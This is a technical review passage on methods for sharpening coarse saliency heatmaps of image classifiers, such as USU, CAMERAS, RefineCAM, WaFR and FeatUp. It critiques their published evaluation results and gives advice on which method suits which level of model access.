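USU beat the interpolation kernels on the centred shapes from the previous section. The table gives the supplement's results for the convolutional network. The last two rows use the true outline of the shape instead of segments found by the software.

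| Method | Overlap | Concentration | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| USU | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| IWMR | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| USU, true outline | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| IWMR, true outline | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

This test suits USU unusually well. Each picture contains one shape, so a segmentation algorithm should find its outline easily, and the ground truth is the area inside that outline. A method that highlighted the most important segment without using the saliency map could score close to 1. IWMR, whose printed formula does not use the map's pattern, did better than USU on both overlap and concentration.

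IWMR's perfect overlap with the true outline shows that the arithmetic works when the method is given that outline, but it doesn't measure how well the method finds an outline in a photograph.

Buono and colleagues also compared infidelity on 1,000 images each from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of ten kinds of object) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds). The numbers below are bilinear interpolation's infidelity divided by USU's, calculated from values in the main text.

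| Images | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61 | 220 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10 | 438 | 405 | 12,000 |
| CUB-200 | 3,000 | 5.6 | 3,600 |

USU reduced infidelity by one to slightly more than four orders of magnitude in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, ResNet50 on CUB-200, the reduction was less than tenfold. The researchers suggest that the fine textures that distinguish bird species limit how well segments work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reduction on the same dataset was about 3,000-fold for VGG16 and even larger for the transformer.

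### Why the infidelity results are hard to believe

Buono and colleagues credit the improvement to conserving mass. But nearest-neighbour interpolation also conserves mass, and its infidelity was 3–5% higher than bilinear interpolation's in all nine settings, so conservation alone evidently doesn't help.

Moving mass within a block shouldn't have reduced infidelity either. As the previous section showed, the maps predicted output changes that were thousands of units too large, so the size of the map's values determines almost the whole score. For a fixed total, the average squared prediction is smallest when the mass is spread evenly.

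We can check this with the earlier block, in which a 16×16-pixel quarter gets 3.92 per pixel and the rest gets 0.03. Quantus, the software library that produced the published scores, hides squares 4 pixels wide by default, and the block contains 64 of them. We assume the image is evenly bright, so the predicted change is proportional to the mass in the hidden square.

```
                      squares in       squares        average squared
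                      the quarter      elsewhere        prediction

nearest-neighbour         16               16               256
USU                       62.7              0.4             984
```

If the model's output barely changes, USU should have almost four times the infidelity of nearest-neighbour interpolation, but the paper reports that USU's infidelity is about 63 times lower for VGG16 on ImageNet. Uneven brightness could alter the comparison, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour USU so strongly.

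A difference in scale is a more likely explanation. If the software divided every map by its highest value before scoring it, USU's bright pixels would make the values in the rest of the map smaller. In the example with the ten-pixel sliver, those values would fall by a factor of 61 and their squares by a factor of about 3,700, which is within the range of the published improvements. Quantus offers this kind of rescaling, although it is off by default.

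The results for different attribution methods also fit this explanation. Buono and colleagues tested seven methods on ImageNet, and USU reduced infidelity by an average factor of 415, with a standard deviation of only 29. They take this consistency as evidence that USU works with any method. However, the initial infidelities ranged from 337 for HiResCAM to 2,295 for FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers. USU reduced these to 0.85 and 6.18, leaving the ratio between them almost unchanged. Dividing every map by about 20 would have had much the same effect.

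This would be easy to test. Captum's *Infidelity* function has an option, also off by default, that applies the correction proposed in the previous section by multiplying each map by the best-fitting constant before calculating the error. If USU still had much lower infidelity with this option on, scale couldn't be the reason.

### A real gain from new model queries

Pixel flipping and ROAD use only the order of the pixels, so rescaling can't affect them. USU also did much better on these tests, where lower scores are better. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the pixel-flipping score fell from 0.60 with bilinear interpolation to 0.27 with USU, and the ROAD score fell from 0.56 to 0.23. Across the nine settings, the pixel-flipping score fell by 0.22 to 0.34.

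These results are the best evidence that USU finds pixels the model depends on, but they don't show that redistributing mass is the reason. USU scores segments by hiding parts of the photograph and recording how the model responds, while the interpolation kernels don't use these responses. Pixel flipping and ROAD then evaluate the map in essentially the same way that USU scores segments.

The supplement lists a variant called USU-Hybrid, apparently another name for IWMR, whose pixel-flipping scores were only 0.01 to 0.03 worse than USU's in all nine settings. If the software followed the printed formula, discarding the pattern in the coarse grid therefore made the scores only slightly worse, and nearly all of the improvement came from the segment scores.

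A fair experiment would compare USU with a map of the segment scores alone, and with RISE or LIME using the same number of model runs. It should also hide pixels differently in the scoring and in the evaluation, because using the same replacement in both would give USU an unfair advantage. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on Deletion and Insertion is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels.

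The extra queries can still be worthwhile because they add information that no kernel can recover from the original grid's 49 numbers. But a user who can run them could also show the segment scores separately, so that viewers can see where those scores differ from the grid.

### Inconsistent figures and missing replications

In five of the nine settings, the infidelity scores for USU and IWMR appear to be swapped between the main text and the supplement. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, for example, the main text gives 221,000 for USU and 245,000 for IWMR, while the supplement gives 245,000 for USU and 221,000 for IWMR. USU scores better in those five settings in the main text, but IWMR scores better in all nine in the supplement. The differences between the two methods are small compared with the gap between either one and bilinear interpolation.

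The averages for CUB-200 are further apart. For Grad-CAM, averaging the three networks' infidelities in the main text gives a reduction by a factor of 18, because the weak ResNet50 result dominates the average. The supplement's average for the same dataset, method and networks gives a factor of 944. The concentration score of IWMR with the true outline also differs, at 0.85 in the main text and 0.93 in the supplement.

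Buono and colleagues had already mentioned USU as earlier work in their 2025 workshop paper, but did not explain how it worked. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication, published reply or public code. Code would be especially useful for IWMR because it would show whether the published results came from the printed formula or from one that still uses the coarse grid.

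## Getting real detail instead of interpolated detail

A fixed kernel can't add real detail to a heatmap, so any method that does needs another source of information. USU, which redistributes each cell's mass, uses extra runs of the model. Other methods use different layers of the network, enlarged or shifted copies of the photograph, or the photograph's colours. The source matters because viewers take a sharp edge in a heatmap as information about the model, but if the edge comes from the photograph, the model may never have used it.

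### Enlarging the photograph instead of the map

The simplest way to get a finer grid is to enlarge the picture before giving it to the network. A ResNet that produces a grid 7 cells wide for a 224-pixel-wide photograph produces one 32 cells wide for a 1,000-pixel-wide copy, so each cell covers only 7 pixels of the original's width. The network computes new values at positions that used to fall between cells, although the larger copy contains no new image detail.

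Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, turned this into a saliency method with five steps.

1. Enlarge the photograph in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels wide.
2. Run the network on each copy, and discard any copy that gets a different label from the original.
3. For the remaining copies, resize the last layer's feature maps and gradients bilinearly to the size of the original photograph.
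4. Average the feature maps over all copies, and average the gradients separately.
5. At each pixel, multiply every averaged feature value by its averaged gradient and add up the products. Then set negative totals to zero and rescale the map.

The last step applies HiResCAM's calculation to averaged inputs. Jalwana and colleagues average over several sizes because individual gradients are noisy and can change a lot when the input changes slightly.

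They tested the method with the pointing game. The table gives the percentage of hits for two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |

CAMERAS helped ResNet50 a lot and VGG16 hardly at all. Jalwana and colleagues attribute this to ResNet50 being the better classifier. The placement error described earlier could also contribute. Half-pixel upsampling moves an ordinary ResNet50 map 15.5 pixels right and down, but on a 1,000-pixel copy the same error is only 3.5 pixels of the original photograph. VGG16 has no such error to reduce. The pointing game checks only the highest pixel, so these scores are little evidence of whether the map's edges are right.

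Jalwana and colleagues also argue from theory that the map must improve steadily as the input gets larger. They base this on their first lemma, that the error of bilinear interpolation depends only on the difference in size between the grid and the image, and grows with it. The lemma is a fair rule of thumb, but it isn't true in general, because the position of the samples matters as well as their number. Here, three evenly spaced samples reproduce a peak that four samples cut off.

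```
position         0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10  11  12

true value       0   1   2   3   4   5   6   5   4   3   2   1   0
3 samples        0   1   2   3   4   5   6   5   4   3   2   1   0
4 samples        0   1   2   3   4   4   4   4   4   3   2   1   0
```

(The lemma excludes perfect matches, but lowering the true value at position 3 by 0.1 gives both rows some error and leaves the four samples worse.) A more serious gap is that the lemma treats the grids from different copies as samples of one true map, when the network computes a new answer for each copy. Its filters have a fixed size, so on a 1,000-pixel copy they cover a much smaller part of the object, and the network may respond to fur where it previously responded to a whole ear.

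Simply enlarging the photograph can make the maps worse. *FeatUp* (2024), a paper on enlarging a network's features, tested this on a vision transformer. The resulting class activation maps had an Average Drop of 13.66, compared with 10.24 for bilinear interpolation (lower is better). CAMERAS averages over several sizes and checks the label, which should limit the damage. But the label can stay the same even when confidence falls sharply, so it's worth recording the class score for every copy.

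The values and edges in a CAMERAS map all come from the model, but they describe how the model responds to the original photograph and enlarged copies of it, not to the original alone.

### Combining early and late layers

Several methods choose the region with a late layer, which distinguishes classes, and draw the detail inside it with an early layer, which has a finer grid.

*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) starts with the last layer's class activation map and works back through earlier layers. At each step, it enlarges the current map bilinearly to the size of the preceding layer's class activation map, divides each value in that earlier map by the average of its block, and multiplies the two maps.

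Suppose a cell in the late map and its neighbours all have the value 8, so enlarging the map gives 8 throughout that cell. The earlier map has four values in the same area.

```
earlier map                 6    2    0    0      average 2
divided by the average      3    1    0    0      average 1
multiplied by 8            24    8    0    0      average 8
```

The average is still 8, so the late layer determines how much importance the area gets and the early layer determines where in the area it goes. If the earlier values had been ten times larger, the result would be the same. This resembles USU, except that the detail comes from the network's early layers instead of hidden segments. (Where neighbouring cells differ, the bilinear step moves some mass between them, so the averages hold only approximately.)

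Poly-CAM weights each feature map without using gradients. It enlarges the map, uses it as a mask on the photograph, and records the class score. One variant shows the model only the area the map highlights, another hides that area, and a third combines both. VGG16 has 1,472 feature maps in the five layers the method uses, so one heatmap takes about 1,500 runs of the model, or about 2,900 for the combined variant.

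Each feature map gets only one weight per class, so a fine edge in the heatmap shows that the network detected the edge, but not that the prediction depended on it. Suppose an early feature map detects vertical lines, and the class score depends on a zebra's stripes. A fence post in the same late-layer cell as the stripes activates the same feature map and gets the same weight, so it appears in the heatmap too.

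Domeniconi and colleagues propose a simpler combination called RefineCAM. It computes a class activation map at several layers, enlarges each one bilinearly to the size of the photograph, and multiplies them together pixel by pixel:

$$L^c_{l,\,\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}$$

Here $l$ is the earliest layer used, and the product includes every chosen layer from there to the deepest. The method then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, a pixel with values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 in three layers has a product of 0.65, while a pixel with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a product of 0.08. The product therefore works like a logical AND, so noise that appears in only one layer mostly disappears.

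Multiplying the maps removes false attribution but also loses more true attribution. A zero in any layer makes the product zero, so earlier maps cannot restore evidence that the deepest map misses, as Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplication also shrinks moderate importance scores, so a pixel with 0.5 in each of four layers ends up with about 0.06.

Misplaced maps make this worse. ResNet-18 positions its cells the same way as ResNet-50, so half-pixel upsampling shifts its deepest map 15.5 pixels right and down, but shifts the map from its earliest stage, which has 56×56 cells, only 1.5 pixels. RefineCAM would then multiply maps that are misaligned by 14 pixels horizontally and vertically, and evidence along the top and left sides of an object could fade. Correcting the position of each layer's map before multiplying avoids this.

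Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the results with ARCC, their combined score, where higher is better. Each entry gives the score before and after refinement.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
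| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Refinement raised 13 of the 20 scores. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, it lowered four of the five scores, cutting ShapleyCAM's by two thirds. It also lowered Guided Grad-CAM's score on all four networks. Guided Grad-CAM already multiplies a coarse map by a pixel-level one, so multiplying again may remove too much.

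The maps in the "before" column come from the earliest layer alone, which few people would use. The table doesn't include the usual alternative, a map from the last layer enlarged with bilinear interpolation. So the table shows that late layers clean up an early map, but not that the result is better than a standard heatmap.

Another experiment suggests that part of the gain comes from making the maps darker. Domeniconi and colleagues compared the product with the geometric mean, which is the $N$th root of the product of the $N$ maps. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so both versions must get the same ROAD score. But Grad-CAM++ had an ARCC score of 0.63 with the product and 0.57 with the geometric mean. The difference must come from the other two parts of ARCC, one of which rewards maps that highlight less. Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that the product filters noise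 better, but both versions rank the pixels identically.

### Hiding smaller parts of the photograph

For methods that hide parts of the photograph, the level of detail depends on the size of the hidden parts and the number of runs.

With RISE's usual 7×7 grid, the bilinear edges of each mask change from fully hidden to fully visible over about 32 pixels, so a mask can't separate two features 10 pixels apart. Smaller cells narrow the blur but add noise. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) found that grids with fewer than 6 cells per side produce maps that converge quickly but are coarse, while grids with more than 12 produce noisy maps unless the user runs more than 10,000 masks.

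Small cells have another disadvantage, which Sakowicz calls "feature slicing". If a cell boundary cuts through an object, the model may not recognise either half, and both halves get too little credit. Sakowicz first drew a mesh over a photograph of several goldfish, giving each fish its own cell. When a new boundary split the most important fish, the map ranked a different fish highest, although the photograph and the model had not changed.

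Sakowicz's alternative, VRISE, replaces the square cells with irregular polygons. It scatters random points over the photograph and assigns each pixel to its nearest point, producing a Voronoi mesh. It draws the polygons at full resolution, softens their edges with a Gaussian blur of adjustable width, and uses up to 1,000 different meshes per heatmap so that no single set of boundaries dominates. It also avoids masks that hide everything or nothing. With 16 cells, each visible with a probability of 12.5%, about 12% of ordinary RISE masks are completely black and give no information about where the evidence is.

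Sakowicz compared the two methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using 7×7 cells for RISE and 49 polygons for VRISE.

| Network and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, RISE | 0.099 | 0.658 | 87.3% |
| ResNet50, VRISE | 0.092 | 0.666 | 86.0% |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.088 | 0.597 | 86.0% |
| VGG16, VRISE | 0.081 | 0.604 | 84.5% |

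The polygons improved Deletion and Insertion slightly and made the pointing game slightly worse. The Insertion gain is hard to interpret because Sakowicz measured 0.658 for unmodified RISE on ResNet50, while the original paper reported 0.727. Sakowicz could not explain this gap, which is about nine times as large as the gain. Changing the shape of the masks evidently does little if their size and number stay the same.

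It is more efficient to concentrate the runs on the important parts of the image. Danese and colleagues' Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR) method does this for photographs larger than the network's usual input.

1. Divide the photograph into 4×4 squares.
2. Hide each square in turn and record how much the class score changes. The method replaces a hidden area with a very coarse mosaic of itself, which preserves the rough colours and removes the detail.
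3. Keep the squares whose effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level, and divide each of them into four.
4. Repeat until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide.
5. Hide random combinations of cells from a 16×16 grid, 127 times, and fit a formula that estimates each cell's effect. Use it to rank the areas that the search left undivided.

The number of runs grows slowly with the size of the photograph. If the search divides at most $k$ squares at each level and the photograph is $L$ pixels wide, the search takes no more than

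$$17 + 4k\,\Big\lceil \log_2 \frac{L}{4 \times 8} \Big\rceil$$

runs. For one small target in an 8,192-pixel image, $k$ is 1 and the logarithm is 8, which gives 49 runs, or 176 with the random combinations. Hiding every 8-pixel square separately would take more than a million.

Danese and colleagues tested this on artificial scenes with one patterned target among similar distractors. WaFR's highest pixel fell on the target in at least 99.5% of cases at every size up to 8,192 pixels per side. With about the same number of runs, RISE's highest pixel fell on the target in 25% of cases at the largest size. When they removed the search and kept only the random combinations, WaFR's average fell from 99.7% to 66.5%.

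These scenes suit the method because a single compact target determines the score. WaFR's pointing score was 0.79 to 0.86 on photographs of industrial defects, depending on the image size, and 0.52 to 0.64 on crops from lymph-node slides. Some of the misses may mark real evidence outside the outlines.

Like any test that hides one block at a time, the search can miss evidence that appears twice. The square with the redundant copy falls below the threshold, so the method never searches inside it. In an example with a model that treats copies as redundant, WaFR found only one target when there were two, and only one when there were four. Extra runs wouldn't help, because the search had already ruled out the squares that contained the others. A target cut into quarters by the grid caused no trouble in the tests, since hiding any part of it still lowered the score.

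For an ordinary 224-pixel photograph, WaFR skips the search and uses 1,023 random combinations of cells from a 16×16 grid. Each cell is 14 pixels wide, so the map is about as coarse as a vision transformer's patches. Danese and colleagues also tried the search at this size, but it did worse on all three of their tests. At this scale, hiding smaller and smaller squares may no longer tell us much about a classifier that responds to whole objects.

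An edge in a WaFR map marks a measured difference, because hiding the square on one side changed the score more than hiding the square on the other, though the grid still determines the edge's exact position. The method gives negative values to all pixels outside the finest squares, but only to keep them at the bottom of the ranking. On a red and blue scale these pixels would look like evidence against the class, so it's best to set them to zero before display.

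### Following the edges in the photograph

Guided upsampling uses the photograph to decide how to enlarge the coarse grid. The idea is that neighbouring pixels with similar colours probably belong to the same object and should get similar values. *FeatUp* builds on a standard version called joint bilateral upsampling. Write $F$ for the coarse values, $G$ for the photograph, $p$ for the pixel to fill in and $q$ for a position in the 3×3 neighbourhood $\Omega$ around it:

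$$\hat F(p) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q\in\Omega} F(q)\;k_{\text{range}}\big(G(p),G(q)\big)\;k_{\text{spatial}}(p,q)$$

The calculation for one pixel has four steps.

1. Look up the coarse value at each of the nine positions, interpolating bilinearly where a position falls between cells.
2. Give each position a spatial weight that decreases with distance along a Gaussian curve.
3. Give each position a range weight that depends on how similar its colours are to those of the pixel. A small trained network makes this comparison.
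4. Multiply the two weights, average the nine coarse values with the resulting weights, and divide by their sum $Z$.

FeatUp applies a stack of these filters to get from the coarse grid to the full image. A simplified case with two cells shows the effect. One cell has the value 8 and the other 0, and two adjacent pixels lie about halfway between them, on opposite sides of a colour edge. Bilinear interpolation gives both pixels about 4. If colour similarity gives the matching cell 90% of the weight, the pixels get

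$$0.9\times 8 + 0.1\times 0 = 7.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times 8 + 0.9\times 0 = 0.8$$

The smooth slope has become a sharp drop exactly at the colour edge.

FeatUp trains the filters on many photographs. It makes slightly altered copies of each one by padding, zooming, cropping and flipping, and runs the original network on each copy. It then adjusts the filters until their detailed output, when altered in the same way and blurred by a learned operation, matches the coarse features the network computed for that copy.

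Slightly shifted copies can reveal real detail inside a cell. Suppose four pixels have the true values 0, 4, 0, 0 and each cell holds the average of two pixels. The original grid contains 2 and 0. If we shift the grid by one pixel, a cell covers the second and third pixels and also holds 2. If no value is negative, the third and fourth pixels must both be 0 because their average is 0, so the second must be 4 and the first 0. Real networks don't average their input this neatly, which is why FeatUp has to learn how the network blurs it.

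FeatUp has two versions, which use this information differently. The implicit version fits a small network to shifted copies of the photograph the user wants to explain. The faster version learns its filters from other photographs, then enlarges a new grid in a single pass without shifted copies.

In the faster version, the model contributes nothing to the heatmap beyond the original grid. Write $W(p,c)$ for the total weight that pixel $p$ gives to cell $c$. This weight depends only on the photograph and the positions. If $w_k$ is the class weight of feature map $k$, we can reorder the sums:

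$$\sum_k w_k \sum_c W(p,c)\,F_k(c) = \sum_c W(p,c)\,\sum_k w_k F_k(c)$$

Enlarging every feature map and then computing the class activation map, as FeatUp does, gives the same result as computing the coarse class activation map first and then enlarging it. A 14×14 class activation map therefore still contains only 196 numbers from the model, and all the detail between them comes from the photograph.

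Other upsamplers get their detail from similar sources. *F-CAM* (2022) adds a trained decoder to the classifier and encourages the boundaries of its maps to follow colour changes. *JAFAR* (2025) learns to compare each pixel with the cells of the coarse grid and uses the results to take a weighted average of the cells' features. *AnyUp* (ICLR 2026) works with features from networks it wasn't trained on. *Upsample Anything* (2025) doesn't need a training dataset. It finds the kernels that best restore the photograph from a shrunken copy, then applies them to the coarse features, so the kernels would be the same for any classifier.

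### Outlines that the model never used

Suppose a model recognises dogs by their snouts, and the coarse grid has high values around the head. Guided upsampling will reshape that region to follow the outline of the head, including the ears. The resulting heatmap makes it look as if the model has learned the shape of a dog's head. A model that relied on the ears could have the same coarse grid and would then produce the same heatmap.

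Jalwana and colleagues made a general version of this objection before FeatUp appeared. They argue that methods that sharpen a map with outside information no longer depend only on the model and so fail basic checks. They therefore used plain bilinear interpolation in CAMERAS.

Guided maps do better when we test them on the model. *FeatUp* tested this on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a vision transformer with 14×14 patches. Average Drop measures how much confidence the model loses when given only the highlighted parts of a photograph. Average Increase is the percentage of photographs for which its confidence rises instead.

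| Enlargement | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| Bilinear | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| CARAFE, an earlier trained upsampler | 10.24 | 4.96 |
| FeatUp, fast version | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, implicit version | 8.84 | 5.60 |

The implicit version improved Average Drop by 1.4 points over bilinear interpolation, and the fast version improved it by 0.4. This fits the idea that shifted copies of the photograph add useful information, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

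These scores can't settle the objection because Average Drop barely penalises a map for highlighting too much. If the model uses only the snout, a heatmap that follows the outline of the whole head still includes the snout and leaves the dog easy to recognise. A ragged blob in the right place might cut through the snout and score worse. The test therefore rewards maps that follow outlines, whether or not the model uses those outlines.

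Randomising the model's weights is a better-known way to check whether a map depends on the model. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting at the output, and makes a new heatmap each time. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't reflect what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018, and several popular methods failed it, though Grad-CAM passed.

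Jalwana and colleagues applied the weight randomisation test to CAMERAS on a ResNet. The maps broke down as soon as they randomised the final layer, as they should. They conjecture that the method will always pass as long as the interpolation is simple and uses only values from the model. The example supports this for one network but doesn't prove it. FeatUp's main experiments cover masking, region labelling and depth estimation, but not weight randomisation, so they don't show how its maps would fare on this test.

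Even passing wouldn't be enough for a guided upsampler. In the two-cell example, suppose randomising the weights changes the grid from 8 and 0 to 3 and 5.

```
                      coarse grid        beside the colour edge

trained model          8       0              7.2     0.8
randomised model       3       5              3.2     4.8
```

The order of the two pixels has reversed, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the maps would show no similarity and the test would pass. But both maps still change abruptly at the colour edge, so we need to compare the positions of the edges instead of the pixel values.

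The same problem affects methods that combine layers. Randomising the last layer changes the late map but leaves the early feature maps unchanged, so Poly-CAM and RefineCAM can produce the same fine edges inside a different region. The edges should change only when the randomisation reaches the early layers, and perhaps not much even then, since random filters also respond to sharp changes in brightness.

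For a quicker version of this check that doesn't alter the model, you can shuffle the cells of the coarse grid at random and enlarge the shuffled grid using the same photograph as a guide. After repeating this about twenty times, you can mark where each map changes sharply. If an outline appears in the shuffled maps as often as in the real one, it comes from the photograph.

A constructed test could go further by ending the important region where the image has no visible edge. For example, one could train a classifier on plain grey shapes that differ only in their left halves. A correct map would fade near the middle of each shape. A guided upsampler has no colour edge to follow there, so it should do no better than a smooth kernel, and any sharp edge it draws along the right-hand outline would be false.

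### Which method to use

The choice depends first on what the user can access. In the table, a run means one pass of an image through the model.

| Method | Needs | Cost for one heatmap | Source of the fine edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMERAS | Feature maps and gradients | About 7 runs, on images with up to 20 times as many pixels | The model's response to enlarged copies |
| RefineCAM | Feature maps, and usually gradients | One map for each layer used | Early layers, where late layers agree |
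| Poly-CAM | Feature maps | About 1,500 to 2,900 runs for VGG16 | Early layers |
| RISE and VRISE | Class scores only | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | The effect of hiding large, blurred areas |
| WaFR | Class scores only | 1,024 runs at 224 pixels, typically a few hundred for larger images | The effect of hiding small squares |
| FeatUp, fast version | Features and a trained upsampler | One run | The photograph |
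| FeatUp, implicit version | Features | Shifted copies, and a small network fitted to each photograph | Shifted copies and the photograph |

If you have full access to a convolutional network, CAMERAS is a sensible first choice. It needs no training, takes few runs and doesn't use the photograph's colours to shape the map. A smaller maximum size is better if the class score falls sharply on the larger copies. RefineCAM takes even less compute and can remove noise from an early-layer map, but its results on Swin-Tiny are a good reason to avoid it for transformers unless you have tested it on your own model.

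If only the class scores are available, the choice of method should depend on image size. WaFR suits large images with small, isolated evidence, such as a scratch on a product. It is a poor choice when several similar objects could each support the prediction. Full access to the model can give better results even for huge images. On whole lymph-node slides, Danese and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located tumours better than WaFR and needed only one run, compared with a median of 176 for WaFR.

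Guided upsampling is useful when the user wants the outline of an object, for example to crop a picture or label regions. It is the wrong tool for checking whether a model relies on a watermark, because it can spread importance from the watermark to a nearby object of similar colour. A guided map published as an explanation should have the nearest-neighbour version beside it.

Sometimes people need to know whether a model used a particular edge. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist who needs to know whether a model considered the irregular border of a mole. None of these heatmaps can show that on its own, but researchers can test it directly by smoothing the border in the photograph, leaving the inside of the mole alone, and checking whether the class score changes. Smoothing a strip of the same size inside the mole provides a comparison.
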